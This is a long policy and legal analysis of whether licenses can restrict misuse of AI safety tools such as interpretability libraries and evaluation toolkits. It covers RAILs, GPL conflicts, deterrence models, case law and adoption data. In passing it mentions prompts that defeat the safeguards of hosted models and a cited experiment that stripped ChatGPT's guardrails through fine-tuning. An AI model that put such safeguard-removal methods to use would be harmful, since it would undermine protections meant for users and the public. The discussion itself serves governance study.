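A narrower clause might work better, such as one that forbids publishing a model after using the library to remove its safeguards. This describes a specific act, and other people can download the published model and test whether it still refuses dangerous requests. The team would still have to show that the person used its library and not a rewritten version. The clause also wouldn't address more powerful models, the team's original concern.

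### Why RAILs conflict with the GPL

A team may be unable to use even a well-written clause if its library contains someone else's GPL code. If the team combines GPL and RAIL-licensed code into one work and distributes it, the RAIL's pass-on clause requires use restrictions that the GPL forbids. The GPL's ban on extra restrictions also causes trouble for the Business Source License. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, explained license conflicts in the same general way while drafting version 3. Version 3 permits a few categories of additional requirements, but not limits on use.

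Contractor and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and note that Apache 2.0 allows people to release modified versions under new terms. A team that builds only on Apache-licensed code can therefore add a behavioral-use clause to its own version, although the original code remains available without one. A lab that combines GPL and RAIL code only for its own use also avoids the conflict, because it doesn't distribute the combined code.

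If the team owns all the code, it might try to publish it under the GPL with an added use restriction. *Protecting free software against confusing additional restrictions* (Siewicz, 2023) explains that version 3 of the GPL lets a recipient remove such a restriction. A U.S. district court interpreted the equivalent provision in the Affero GPL differently. The database company Neo4j had added a ban on selling its software, and another company removed the ban from its own version. The Open Source Initiative's *User beware* reports that the court ruled against the removal because the provision limits what licensees may add, not what the owner may. The Initiative argues that this contradicts the drafters' intent. Given this disagreement, an owner who wants use restrictions would do better to choose a different license.

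The documentation for the file-sharing program ccBT applies both GPL version 2 and a RAIL to the same code and requires users to comply with every term of both. It describes the GPL as letting users run the software for any purpose, a freedom the RAIL takes away. Anyone who wants to publish an improved version of ccBT has to include the RAIL's restrictions to comply with the RAIL and omit them to comply with the GPL.

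## Arguments for and against restricting safety tools by license

A team that has drafted a clear clause and uses no GPL code still has to decide whether a restriction would do more good than harm. One might be worth considering because tools that explain or test AI models can also help people improve those models or weaken their safeguards. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), an interpretability paper, lists dual use as the main negative impact of its research. To limit the risk, it reports aggregate results and omits harmful prompts.

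The results of an evaluation can be sensitive too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Naam calls this irresponsible in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), because the public needs such information to judge the state of AI for itself.

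A license could not have replaced these redactions. A competitor who reads a finding can act on it without copying any code or text.

Contractor and colleagues make a mostly practical case for licenses. A developer can attach one today, whereas legislation and lawsuits take years. (Their example is the U.S. government's 2020 suit against Facebook over its 2012 purchase of Instagram.) They also think that a restriction signals that the owner takes ethical responsibilities seriously, and that common use of such terms would encourage responsible behavior. But attaching a license takes little effort, so the signal may not mean much. They concede that unenforced licenses could add to "ethics washing", the shallow appearance of ethical behavior.

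The argument that license restrictions influence companies is more persuasive. Corporate lawyers review each tool's license before engineers may use it, so companies may obey a restriction without anyone suing them. According to The Gradient, IBM once asked the developer of a JavaScript code-checking library for an exemption from the rule that people use it "for Good, not Evil". Even a vague restriction got a large company's attention, though it is unclear whether it prevented any harm.

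### A viral license for AI safety

In *A Viral License for AI Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Kozak propose using licenses modeled on the GPL to influence how companies build the most powerful AI systems. They reason that AI researchers mostly build on existing code and models, almost all of which have permissive licenses. If researchers instead released their work under a license that required safety practices and applied the same terms to anything built on it, the requirement would spread with the code. The first artificial general intelligence would then be more likely to come from a developer who had accepted those practices.

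Besides the pass-on clause, they suggest several terms that a license might include:

- an external audit;
- a check before release, such as review by an outside safety researcher or a week's notice to the community;
- a fixed list of safety practices, including attacks on the developer's own model to find its faults;
- a duty to share earnings above a certain level of success;
- a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to success, and to help it instead.

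Unlike a RAIL, which lists prohibited uses, most of these terms describe what developers must do. This avoids having to separate safety research from capability research. An outsider may not be able to tell why a company ran an interpretability library, but can ask to see its audit report.

The license would also need to cover safety practices not yet invented. Vendrov and Kozak consider a clause that would apply the latest version of the license to code released under any earlier one, although they expect it to deter potential users. A committee of respected people in AI safety and policy could judge violations, perhaps using an automated test instead of deciding case by case. Courts would be the last resort. For a drastic violation, the license might require all participants to stop publishing work that builds on the licensed code.

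The developers of ml5.js, a machine-learning library, proposed a committee to maintain a code of conduct and judge violations. The Gradient points out that someone who wanted to weaken the license could try to do so by changing who sits on the committee. The developers acknowledged the trade-off.

The first commenter on the essay objected that large companies already avoid GPL code and write their own closed versions, and could hardly imagine software so good that Google would accept viral terms to get it. The essay's defense was that the GPL threatens a company's ability to keep its software proprietary, while most of the safety terms would add only a small overhead. The exception was the clause on later versions, which might give outsiders too much control over a company. The commenter partly accepted this defense.

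However, this defense does not address the proposed pass-on clause, which, read literally, requires anyone who builds on the code to *publish* the results. The GPL's copyleft terms, by contrast, cover only versions that a company distributes. A duty to publish would also conflict with the proposed checks before release. Vendrov and Kozak could fix this by applying the clause only to work that a developer chooses to distribute, but then a company could use the code internally without accepting any duties.

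Another commenter doubted that anyone could turn broad principles into terms clear enough for a company lawyer to apply. Vendrov and Kozak want both principles and specific clauses, clearly separated. They note that environmental treaties seem to work best with specific milestones, but that the Helsinki Accords changed how governments behaved without being legally binding. The first commenter likewise saw some value in even a toothless license, because it would put a reminder about safety in every code repository.

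### Who complies

Vendrov and Kozak leave open whether a license would deter friendly users without affecting malicious ones. There is good reason to expect that it would. A person who plans to use a tool for fraud is already willing to break the law, and a license adds little to the risk they face. A conscientious researcher, however, may give up on the tool because of one unclear phrase.

Suppose a library has 100 careful users and 10 careless ones, and a new restriction drives away 30 careful users and one careless one. The careless share rises from 9% to 11%. The restriction might still be worthwhile if that one careless user would have done great harm, but the owner has to weigh this against the work the 30 careful users would have done.

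A license might also give a tool's owner false confidence. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warns that RAILs lack legal precedents and reliable enforcement, so developers who use them may wrongly assume that people are obeying the terms. A team that trusts its license might publish attack prompts it would otherwise have kept private, which would make misuse more likely.

Restrictions also reduce outside scrutiny. Contractor and colleagues favor restrictions but acknowledge that openness lets others verify methods and makes it easier for newcomers to do research. Verification is especially important for evaluation tools. If a company says its model passed a safety test, outsiders need to run the same test to check the result, and some of the most useful critics may work for competitors.

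Vague or broad terms can exclude the wrong people. An essay in The Gradient imagines a library for building neural networks under the Do No Harm License, which excludes organizations that support nuclear energy or warfare. Neural networks are useful for detecting malicious software, which nuclear plants clearly need to do. The same license on an AI evaluation toolkit would stop a defense contractor from using it to test its own systems for dangerous behavior. The essay therefore argues for licenses with a short list of specific prohibitions, which users can treat as a checklist.

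Even specific terms cause problems when a toolkit has many contributors. Suppose one lab contributes tests that only universities and nonprofits may use, and another contributes tests that nobody with military funding may use. A university with a defense grant can run only the first lab's tests, and a company without military funding can run only the second's. Neither can report a score on the complete toolkit, so their results are hard to compare. Contractor and colleagues also cite research in which permissive licenses attracted more community contributions, sometimes to the point that developers abandoned competing projects with more restrictive licenses. They hope that a few standard licenses will become popular. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* likewise cites concern that unstandardized clauses confuse users.

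People excluded by a license can write a replacement, though this is easier for some parts of a tool than others. In recent METR research, AI models did better at coding than at tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A company can therefore have a model rewrite a restricted test runner, but may still need people to decide what to test. Once the original team publishes its design, though, the company can use it to write similar tasks. A restriction has more effect on a large collection of expert-written test questions, which would take much longer to replace.

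### When a license deters

Contractor and colleagues advise owners to ask how they would detect a violation, what its consequences would be, and how they would enforce the terms. A simple model combines these questions. A license deters a user who weighs costs and benefits if

**G < D × E × P**

G is the user's gain from the forbidden use. D is the chance that the owner detects it, E is the chance that enforcement succeeds after detection, and P is the penalty, including legal costs and damage to the user's reputation. The right-hand side is the expected penalty.

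G is often smaller than it looks. If a company could rewrite the tool for $200,000, it gains at most $200,000 by breaking the license, even if the project is worth millions. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The bank is the one described earlier, which can't tell whether a "safety research only" clause lets it repair its chatbot.

| User | Gain (G) | Detection (D) | Enforcement (E) | Penalty (P) | Expected penalty | Does the license deter? |
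|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, forbidden use | $200,000 | 10% | 50% | $5,000,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Anonymous user, forbidden use | $1,000 | 10% | 1% | $20,000 | $20 | No |
| Bank, unclear use | $30,000 | 20% | 10% | $2,000,000 | $40,000 | Yes |

The large company would profit from breaking the license if the chance of detection fell below 8%, which could easily happen with an interpretability library because its misuse is so hard to detect. The enforcement figure may also be too high. Contractor and colleagues give the example of a large corporation violating an independent developer's terms. If such a developer has only a 5% chance of enforcing the license, the expected penalty falls to $25,000. They suggest that developers could publish lists of violations and find lawyers to pursue several cases together for free, which would raise both E and the harm to a violator's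 reputation. This analysis assumes that courts would uphold the restriction.

Better detection would not deter the anonymous user. Even if the owner noticed every violation, the expected penalty would be only $200, because the owner would rarely be able to identify the violator or collect anything. Hosting the tool would help more, although a user might open another account after the owner closed the first.

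The license can deter a bank with a harmless purpose, because the bank has more to lose than an anonymous user and is easier to find. Clearer wording would make the bank less wary by reducing the chance that the software's owner could win a case against it, but harsher penalties would deter it further.

A company deterred from using the tool may also carry on with the forbidden project, since it can spend $200,000 on its own version. The restriction makes the project more expensive, which will stop the company only if the project was barely worth doing. If the tool costs little to rewrite, the added expense is small.

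### What two or four years buy

The usual terms of delayed-open licenses, two and four years, are long compared with the pace of AI. One way to measure that pace is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

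Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier measurements. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 5.5 months for closed models and 3.9 months for open-weight ones. The table shows how much longer the tasks would become during each delay. The last row uses a much slower pace for comparison.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Growth in four years |
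|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 5.5 months | About 21 times | About 424 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 16 times |

The four-year figures are unreliable as forecasts. METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than real work. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks, though it has since added longer ones. Naam compares projections based on METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected lengths of tasks that models complete 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied.

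Progress also appears to be accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimates capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even under the slowest assumption in the table, by the time a tool released today became open source, models would be able to handle tasks four times as long as they can now.

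Open-weight models matter here because many interpretability tools need access to a model's weights. Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones vary with the test:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that several leading open-weight models were two to six months behind at launch. On December 3, 2026, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.
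- Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a larger gap in cybersecurity.
- *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

Suppose a team publishes an interpretability library in December 2026 under a license that makes it open source after two years. Even if downloadable models lag the best closed models by ten months, anyone will be able to download a model as good as the best closed models of December 2026 by about October 2027. The library becomes open source 14 months after that, or 38 months after under a four-year term.

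By the time the restrictions end, the library may no longer work on current models, and opening it would then do little harm or good. If it still works, the license will have restricted it while models were weaker and opened it once they were stronger. A four-year term would open it when models were stronger still. Waiting improves safety only if people use the time to prepare, for example by fixing the weaknesses the library can expose.

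### Revenue and safety need different delays

Software companies that delay open release usually do so to protect their revenue, and the delay works best when the software changes fast. Evaluation toolkits change fast because new models need new tests, so a one-year delay might protect the owner's sales almost as well as a two-year one.

A delay meant for safety has to keep the dangerous material away from people who might misuse it. Delayed-open licenses leave the code readable from the first day, so the owner has to withhold that material or use gated access. The right length for the delay also depends on how long it takes to remove the danger, which is unrelated to a standard term of two or four years.

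For example, a team might discover that its test prompts defeat the safeguards of several hosted models. It could send the prompts to the developers, wait, perhaps for weeks, until they fix the problem, and then publish. With open-weight models, a developer can release a corrected version but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. The prompts would still work on those copies however long the team waited, though people may eventually lose interest in an outdated model.

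Commercial and safety motives for restricting a release can be hard to tell apart from outside. Anthropic's redactions kept information from other AI developers, which could protect Anthropic's lead, slow a dangerous race, or both. A team that needs income and has dangerous material can at least separate the two motives in its own release. It could sell its toolkit under a two-year delayed-open license and withhold the attack prompts until the affected developers are ready, whether that is before or after the change date.

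## Whether courts and regulators would back the restrictions

The deterrence calculation includes E, the chance that enforcement succeeds once an owner notices a violation. If courts refused to uphold the restriction, E would be close to zero.

Suppose a nonprofit lab publishes a toolkit for tracing a model's errors to their causes. The toolkit contains code, test problems that the lab's experts wrote, and the weights of small classifiers that the lab trained to recognize errors from a model's internal values. The license allows use "for safety research only". An AI company downloads everything, uses the code and classifiers to find out why its programming model makes mistakes, and trains a stronger model partly on the test problems. One of its engineers then describes the project at a conference, so the lab has proof.

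*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) addresses most of the legal questions the lab would face. Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley is a law professor at Stanford. They studied the terms that companies attach to generative models and their outputs, and doubt that most would hold up in court. The lab is in a stronger position than those companies in one respect, because humans wrote much of what it published.

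### Copyright in code, weights and test data

Code has the strongest copyright protection if a person wrote it. The U.S. Copyright Office will not register material that a machine produced without creative input from a human. In its 2023 guidance, the Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because someone who asks for a poem in Shakespeare's style does not choose the rhymes. The same reasoning seems to apply to code from a programming assistant. If the lab's staff prompted a model to write most of the toolkit, the lab may own only the parts that people wrote or substantially revised.

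Henderson and Lemley give two main reasons to doubt that copyright covers weights. First, people choose only the data and the training method, and the training process sets the numbers. People therefore have no more control over the result than they would by writing a prompt. Second, weights are functional. They amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and U.S. copyright law excludes procedures and methods of operation.

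A model's owner could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, even though people can't easily read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation of text a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. They cite scholars with similar doubts about Canadian and EU law.

The owner might argue instead that the weights contain a copy of its training data. Most AI companies would find this argument awkward because they do not own most of that data and tend to argue in other lawsuits that their models rarely, if ever, reproduce it. The lab does own its test problems, but a classifier that only labels errors is unlikely to contain their text.

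The test problems have fairly good copyright protection because experts wrote each one. A dataset scraped from the web and filtered automatically has much less. The United States has no separate database right, and copyright there protects a collection only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively.

Even so, the company could argue that training on the problems was fair use, which needs no permission. AI companies make the same argument about training on web pages. The lab could answer that the copying destroys the value of the work, because training on a test ruins it as a test. If the court sided with the company, the lab would have no copyright claim over the training, whatever the license terms.

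The company could also have avoided infringing the code's copyright by having an AI model rewrite the program from a description. A model given the original code might reproduce parts of it, and the lab could then try to show that the two programs were substantially similar. Developers argued over this problem in 2026 after an AI-assisted rewrite of chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings. As rewriting gets easier, companies have less reason to break a license or to accept its terms.

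### Whether the company accepted the license

The lab probably has only a contract claim over the weights, so it would have to show that the company agreed to the license terms. It would not have to show this for a copyright claim over the code.

U.S. courts accept many forms of online agreement, as long as the user had reasonable notice of the terms. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, distinguished several types. "Clickwrap" agreements, which users must click to accept, are enforceable, while "browsewrap" agreements, which post terms on a site and treat use as acceptance, are not. "Sign-in wrap" agreements, which state near a button that continuing means accepting, fall between the two.

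*Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an older browsewrap case, is close to the lab's situation because it concerned free software. Users clicked a button to download the program, but had to scroll further down the page to find any mention of the license. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that they had not agreed to it. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the bookseller linked to its terms on every page, near buttons that customers had to click. The Ninth Circuit still considered this too little notice.

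A student who installs the toolkit with one command may never see the license file, and could rely on these cases. The company would have more trouble arguing that the terms were hard to find if its lawyers had reviewed the license before letting engineers use the toolkit.

The lab can avoid most of this uncertainty by requiring a click before download, as Meta and Stability AI do on their official download pages. But Henderson and Lemley also found a page where anyone could use a Stability AI image model without seeing any terms.

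### A condition or a promise

The lab can sue for copyright infringement only if the company copied, adapted or distributed the code without permission. Whether it had permission depends on whether "for safety research only" is a condition, which limits the permission itself, or a covenant, which is a separate promise by someone who has permission. Breaking a condition can be infringement, but breaking a covenant is at most a breach of contract.

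*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) favors licensors. Robert Jacobsen managed an open-source software project for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files without the author credits and descriptions of changes that the license required. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, held that these requirements were conditions that Jacobsen could enforce through copyright, even though he gave the software away.

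The Ninth Circuit set a limit two years later in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft, and Blizzard's terms forbade players to use bots. The court held that a player who used one broke a contractual promise but did not infringe copyright. Violating a license term is infringement only if the violation involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work.

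The AI company would argue that, like the players, it had permission to download the toolkit, and that the lab is objecting to what it did with the results. The lab would reply that the company copied the code onto its servers for a purpose the license excluded. Developers often release code for noncommercial use only, and Henderson and Lemley regard copyright suits over such limits as nothing new.

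A restriction's wording can help either the lab or the licensee. "You may copy and modify the Toolkit only for safety research" limits copying and modification, which copyright lets the lab control. "You will not use findings from the Toolkit to build stronger models" limits the use of findings, which copyright does not cover. Calling this second rule a condition, as BigCode does with its restrictions, may not make it one.

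A clause that ends the license after a violation gives the lab another argument, because the company no longer has permission to make copies. But the company may have finished using the toolkit by then.

If the lab had added its restriction to a GPL-family license, the company might try to remove it, as another company did with Neo4j's ban on selling its software. The court ruled against that removal in *Neo4j v. Suhy*, but the ruling concerned who may delete an added restriction. It does not show that a court would enforce a limit on the purpose of research.

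### When copyright law overrides the contract

Suppose the company clicked "I agree" and the lab sues it for breach of contract. Contract law is state law in the United States, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption stops people from using state law to restrict what Congress left everyone free to copy, so it can apply even to material that has no copyright. The lab therefore can't avoid preemption by conceding that copyright doesn't protect its weights.

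Appeals courts disagree about when preemption defeats a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold a database under a license that barred commercial use, and the Seventh Circuit enforced the license against a buyer who ignored it. The court reasoned that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright. Many courts follow this decision.

The Second Circuit took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law preempted the contract claim because it was an attempt to control copying.

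Judge William Alsup, of a federal trial court in California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from the social network X. Alsup ruled that enforcing X's terms would frustrate the aims of copyright law, because X would gain a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users, and fair use would disappear. Courts had seldom tested contracts against those aims. He distinguished X's terms from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated companies. A public toolkit license isn't negotiated either, but it affects far fewer people than X's terms do.

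Henderson and Lemley expect different restrictions to fare differently:

- **Bans on competition** are the most likely to fail. When an AI company forbids people to train rival models on its chatbot's outputs, it is trying to control the copying of material it doesn't own, much as Genius did.
- **Bans on commercial use** have better prospects. Courts that follow *ProCD* would probably enforce them, and other courts might treat them like a requirement to pay for commercial use.
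- **Bans on harmful use** also have several ways to survive. A rule against impersonation protects privacy, for example, and a court could treat this purpose as the "extra element" that distinguishes a contract claim from a copyright claim. If more judges adopt Alsup's approach, however, these bans could fail too.

The lab's restriction has features of both a harmful-use ban and a competition ban. The lab would argue that it protects the public from dangerous models, while the company would object that it stops a developer from improving its product. A safety motive is more believable from a nonprofit with no model to sell. If a leading AI developer published the same toolkit under the same license, a court might well see the restriction as a way to hold back rivals.

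That suspicion could also damage the copyright claim over the code. The doctrine of copyright misuse lets courts refuse to enforce a copyright that its owner is using to control more than the copyrighted work. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), the Fourth Circuit applied the doctrine to a software license with a 99-year ban on competing. The Functional Source License should be less exposed, because it stops people from selling the licensed software as a rival product but lets them write their own.

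Preemption is most damaging where the owner has no other claim. If a court threw out the contract claim, the lab could still sue for infringement over its code and perhaps its test problems, but it would probably have no claim left over the weights.

### Who is bound

Unlike copyright, which binds everyone, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. This matters because people often re-upload models with the license terms changed or missing. The table assumes that the restriction is a condition and that preemption doesn't defeat the contract.

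| How the company got the toolkit | Code | Weights | Expert-written test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| It clicked "I agree" | Copyright and contract | Contract | Copyright, unless the use was fair, and contract |
| It downloaded a public copy without clicking | Copyright, and contract if it knew the terms | Contract, if it knew the terms | Copyright, unless the use was fair, and contract if it knew the terms |
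| It got a copy from someone else, with no license attached | Copyright | Probably nothing | Copyright, unless the use was fair |

In the last case, the lab might sue whoever removed the license. But if that person is a student with no money, winning would achieve little, and the company could go on using the weights.

Laws against hacking are unlikely to fill this gap. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to access information does not violate the main federal hacking law just by using that information for a forbidden purpose. The law might apply if the company had broken into a gated repository. Henderson and Lemley also think it a stretch to call it hacking when someone removes the safeguards from a model whose weights they already have. The Copyright Office took a similar position when AI researchers asked for an exemption from a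 separate law that bans breaking digital locks.

### Whether users can enforce a license

A small lab may not want to sue a large company for violating its license. *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio*, a California case about software in televisions, tests whether someone other than the copyright owner can enforce a license.

The Conservancy, a nonprofit that promotes open-source software, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found that it contained software licensed under version 2 of the GPL. The license requires a company that distributes such software to supply the source code or offer it to "any third party". The Conservancy asked for the code, and Vizio repeatedly sent versions that were incomplete or would not compile, according to heise online's *TV Software*. In 2021 the Conservancy sued Vizio as a customer, for breach of contract. Copyright holders had brought all the earlier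 U.S. cases over this license, according to DLA Piper (2026).

Vizio argued that copyright law preempted the claim. A federal judge disagreed, finding that the duty to share source code adds an extra element beyond copyright, and returned the case to state court. The ruling did not bind the state court, so Vizio could raise the argument again there. But in December 2023 the state judge denied Vizio's request for judgment without a trial, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy.

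heise reports that interim decisions in 2023 treated the GPL as a contract that people other than copyright holders can enforce. That now looks too strong. In February 2026 the judge found the issue unsettled and left it for a jury, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026). The answer depends partly on disputed evidence about what the license was intended to do. The Conservancy also argues that Vizio made a direct promise, because a menu on the television offered the source code and an employee of the Conservancy accepted the offer through customer support. The parties dispute when this happened and who made the request.

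The court scheduled the jury trial to begin on August 10, 2026, according to PPC Land. A verdict would not bind other courts, but a win for the Conservancy would encourage similar suits.

Even a win might not help people who want to enforce behavioral-use clauses. The GPL entitles a broad group of people to something definite, the source code, while a "for safety research only" clause gives nothing explicit to anyone outside the agreement. If the stronger model later helped a criminal attack a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to show that the lab and the company meant the restriction to benefit hospitals like it. The lab could make this easier by naming in the license who else may enforce it.

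An earlier ruling in the case shows how narrowly a court may interpret such duties. In December 2025 the judge decided that version 2 of the GPL does not require Vizio to let customers reinstall modified software on their televisions or to keep the devices working afterward. The Software Freedom Conservancy calls the ruling irrelevant because the group never claimed that devices must keep working. It still argues that Vizio owes customers the scripts used to install the software. A safety license that requires an audit would likewise need to state whether the company must publish the results and fix the problems the auditor finds.

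### What the lab could win

If the lab proves infringement, it can ask for an injunction and money. The injunction would stop the company from using the code, but probably not from selling the stronger model. Copyright law treats the model as a derivative of the toolkit only if the two are substantially similar, and a programming model doesn't resemble a tool for finding its errors.

A lab that gives its work away would also struggle to recover much money, because it has lost no sales. It could claim the company's profits from infringing, but would need to connect them to the toolkit. U.S. law offers statutory damages instead, generally up to $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The lab qualifies only if it registered its copyright in time, normally before the infringement or within three months of publication. Even $150,000 is less than the $200,000 a company might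 save by not writing its own version, though the company could also face legal fees and bad publicity.

Damages for breach of contract are no easier to calculate. In the Vizio case, the court could order Vizio to hand over the source code. The lab's company promised only to refrain from something, and it has already broken that promise.

Setting a price for restricted uses would make the license easier to enforce. If the lab offered free use for safety research and charged $500,000 for any other use, a court could measure the loss by the unpaid fee. Henderson and Lemley say a promise to pay is also less likely to be preempted, even in courts that are otherwise strict about preemption. The Business Source License already requires users to buy a commercial license for reserved uses. But the lab wants to prevent some uses, and a price would let any company with enough money buy permission. Courts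 can therefore protect the revenue from a tool more easily than they can keep the tool from people who would misuse it.

### Why model makers had not sued

As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model maker that had asked a court for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. OpenAI had suspended accounts, including that of a developer whose bot imitated the U.S. presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Meta had sent takedown notices over unofficial copies of its first Llama model. Henderson and Lemley also describe companies threatening to enforce their terms.

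The companies had opportunities to enforce their licenses. Many people had used open image models to make sexual images of others without consent, which nearly all of the models' licenses forbid. Cost does not explain why the companies did not act, since some are among the largest in the world and lawyers might take the worst cases for free.

Henderson and Lemley suspect that the companies see how weak their legal position is. AI companies also have reason to fear winning, because they train on other people's websites, sometimes against the sites' terms, and a decision that strengthened terms of use could limit their training data. Losing might encourage more judges to adopt Alsup's approach. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in early 2025 whose outputs resembled those of OpenAI's o1, people accused it of stealing intellectual property. A lawsuit would have raised the question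 of why OpenAI may learn from the public's writing if others may not learn from OpenAI's outputs.

A nonprofit lab would be a more sympathetic plaintiff because it sells no competing model and probably hasn't scraped the web. It also owns human-written code, which gives it a stronger claim than a company with only weights to protect. Its main difficulty would be paying for a long case.

The terms can have an effect even without lawsuits. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that a corporate user may comply just to avoid litigation it would probably win. They also cite research finding that people feel bound by contracts that the law would not enforce. Machine learning researchers tend to take terms seriously, and one reportedly quit Google because he thought the company had trained on GPT-4 outputs. Even an unenforceable clause could therefore drive away some of a safety tool's careful users.

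Chae and colleagues share the doubts about copyright in weights but draw a different conclusion. They propose licenses that are written for open weights and incorporate a standard use policy. Such licenses would give users clearer notice, but they would not create a copyright in the weights or stop a court from finding the contract preempted.

### Laws instead of licenses

Henderson and Lemley prefer that legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. Legislation goes through a political process with public oversight, while a company writes its license terms alone and may enforce those that protect its business before those that protect other people. Many uses that licenses prohibit are already illegal. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images without consent. The suit relied on California's unfair competition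 law, so the city did not need to show that anyone had accepted a license.

The paper acknowledges a drawback to its proposal: the First Amendment prevents U.S. governments from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a private license can prohibit. It also recommends that model makers rely more on technical safeguards, though it describes these as brittle. In one experiment it cites, researchers used OpenAI's customization service to remove the safety guardrails from a version of ChatGPT for less than a dollar.

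A law would be harder to write for the lab's toolkit than for sexual images. A ban on "using interpretability tools to build stronger models" would have to separate safety work from capability work, the same problem that made the license clause fail. Legislators could instead regulate the stronger model directly, for example by requiring tests before its release, whichever tools the company used to build it.

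### Laws that rely on licenses

Some lawmakers and officials have tried to use licenses for enforcement. The U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, asked in 2024 how to handle open-weight models. Meta pointed to the use policy for Llama 2 as one of its safeguards. One option the agency's report mentioned was requiring government approval of a model's license before release.

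California's AI Transparency Act goes further. As enacted in 2024, it requires covered AI providers to put a hidden, traceable disclosure in content their systems generate. If a provider licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to include this disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

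Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will work for open weights, arguing that people who download a model will have little incentive to obey the license if it is unenforceable. However, the act requires a licensee to stop using the model after revocation, so this duty does not depend entirely on copyright or contract. The harder cases involve people who get a re-uploaded copy and may never have been licensees, and providers that cannot learn what happens on other people's computers.

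The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. A developer is exempt from these duties if it publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source license that lets others access, use, modify and distribute the model. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does.

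A model licensed only for safety research would be unlikely to qualify for the exemption, because its license prohibits most uses. The case for a model under a RAIL is stronger, since the license permits every use except those it lists as forbidden, although it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. The exemption makes little difference to the lab, because its code, test problems and small classifiers are not general-purpose models. It matters more to a developer that releases a large open-weight model for safety researchers to study. If the developer restricts that model to research, it could lose the exemption and have to produce the extra documentation.

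## How often restricted licenses are chosen, and whether they survive reuse

Even a restriction that courts would uphold has little effect if few authors choose it, or if other people drop its terms when they reuse the work. Researchers can study both problems on Hugging Face, because owners of models and datasets can declare a license in a field on each page. Some teams have counted these declared licenses, and others have traced them from datasets to the models trained on them, and from models to the software that uses them.

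This research covers behavioral-use licenses much better than delayed-open ones. The main audits sort licenses into groups such as permissive, copyleft and noncommercial. They have no group for delayed-open licenses, so they can't show how many AI projects have chosen one.

### A rising count and a falling share

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that about 40,000 repositories had behavioral-use licenses at the end of 2023. In January 2024 they counted 41,700 model repositories under RAILs on Hugging Face and another 3,566 under Meta's Llama 2 license. RAILs covered 24.0% of the 174,163 model repositories that declared any license, second to Apache 2.0 at 38.1%. In September 2022 their share was 1%, or 209 repositories.

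McDuff and colleagues attribute much of the growth in RAILs to a few prominent projects and their derivatives, so these figures do not represent 41,700 separate decisions to restrict a model. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, came with a RAIL whose pass-on clause also covers modified versions, and text-to-image models were the most common type under these licenses. RAILs ranked lower by downloads, in fourth place behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses.

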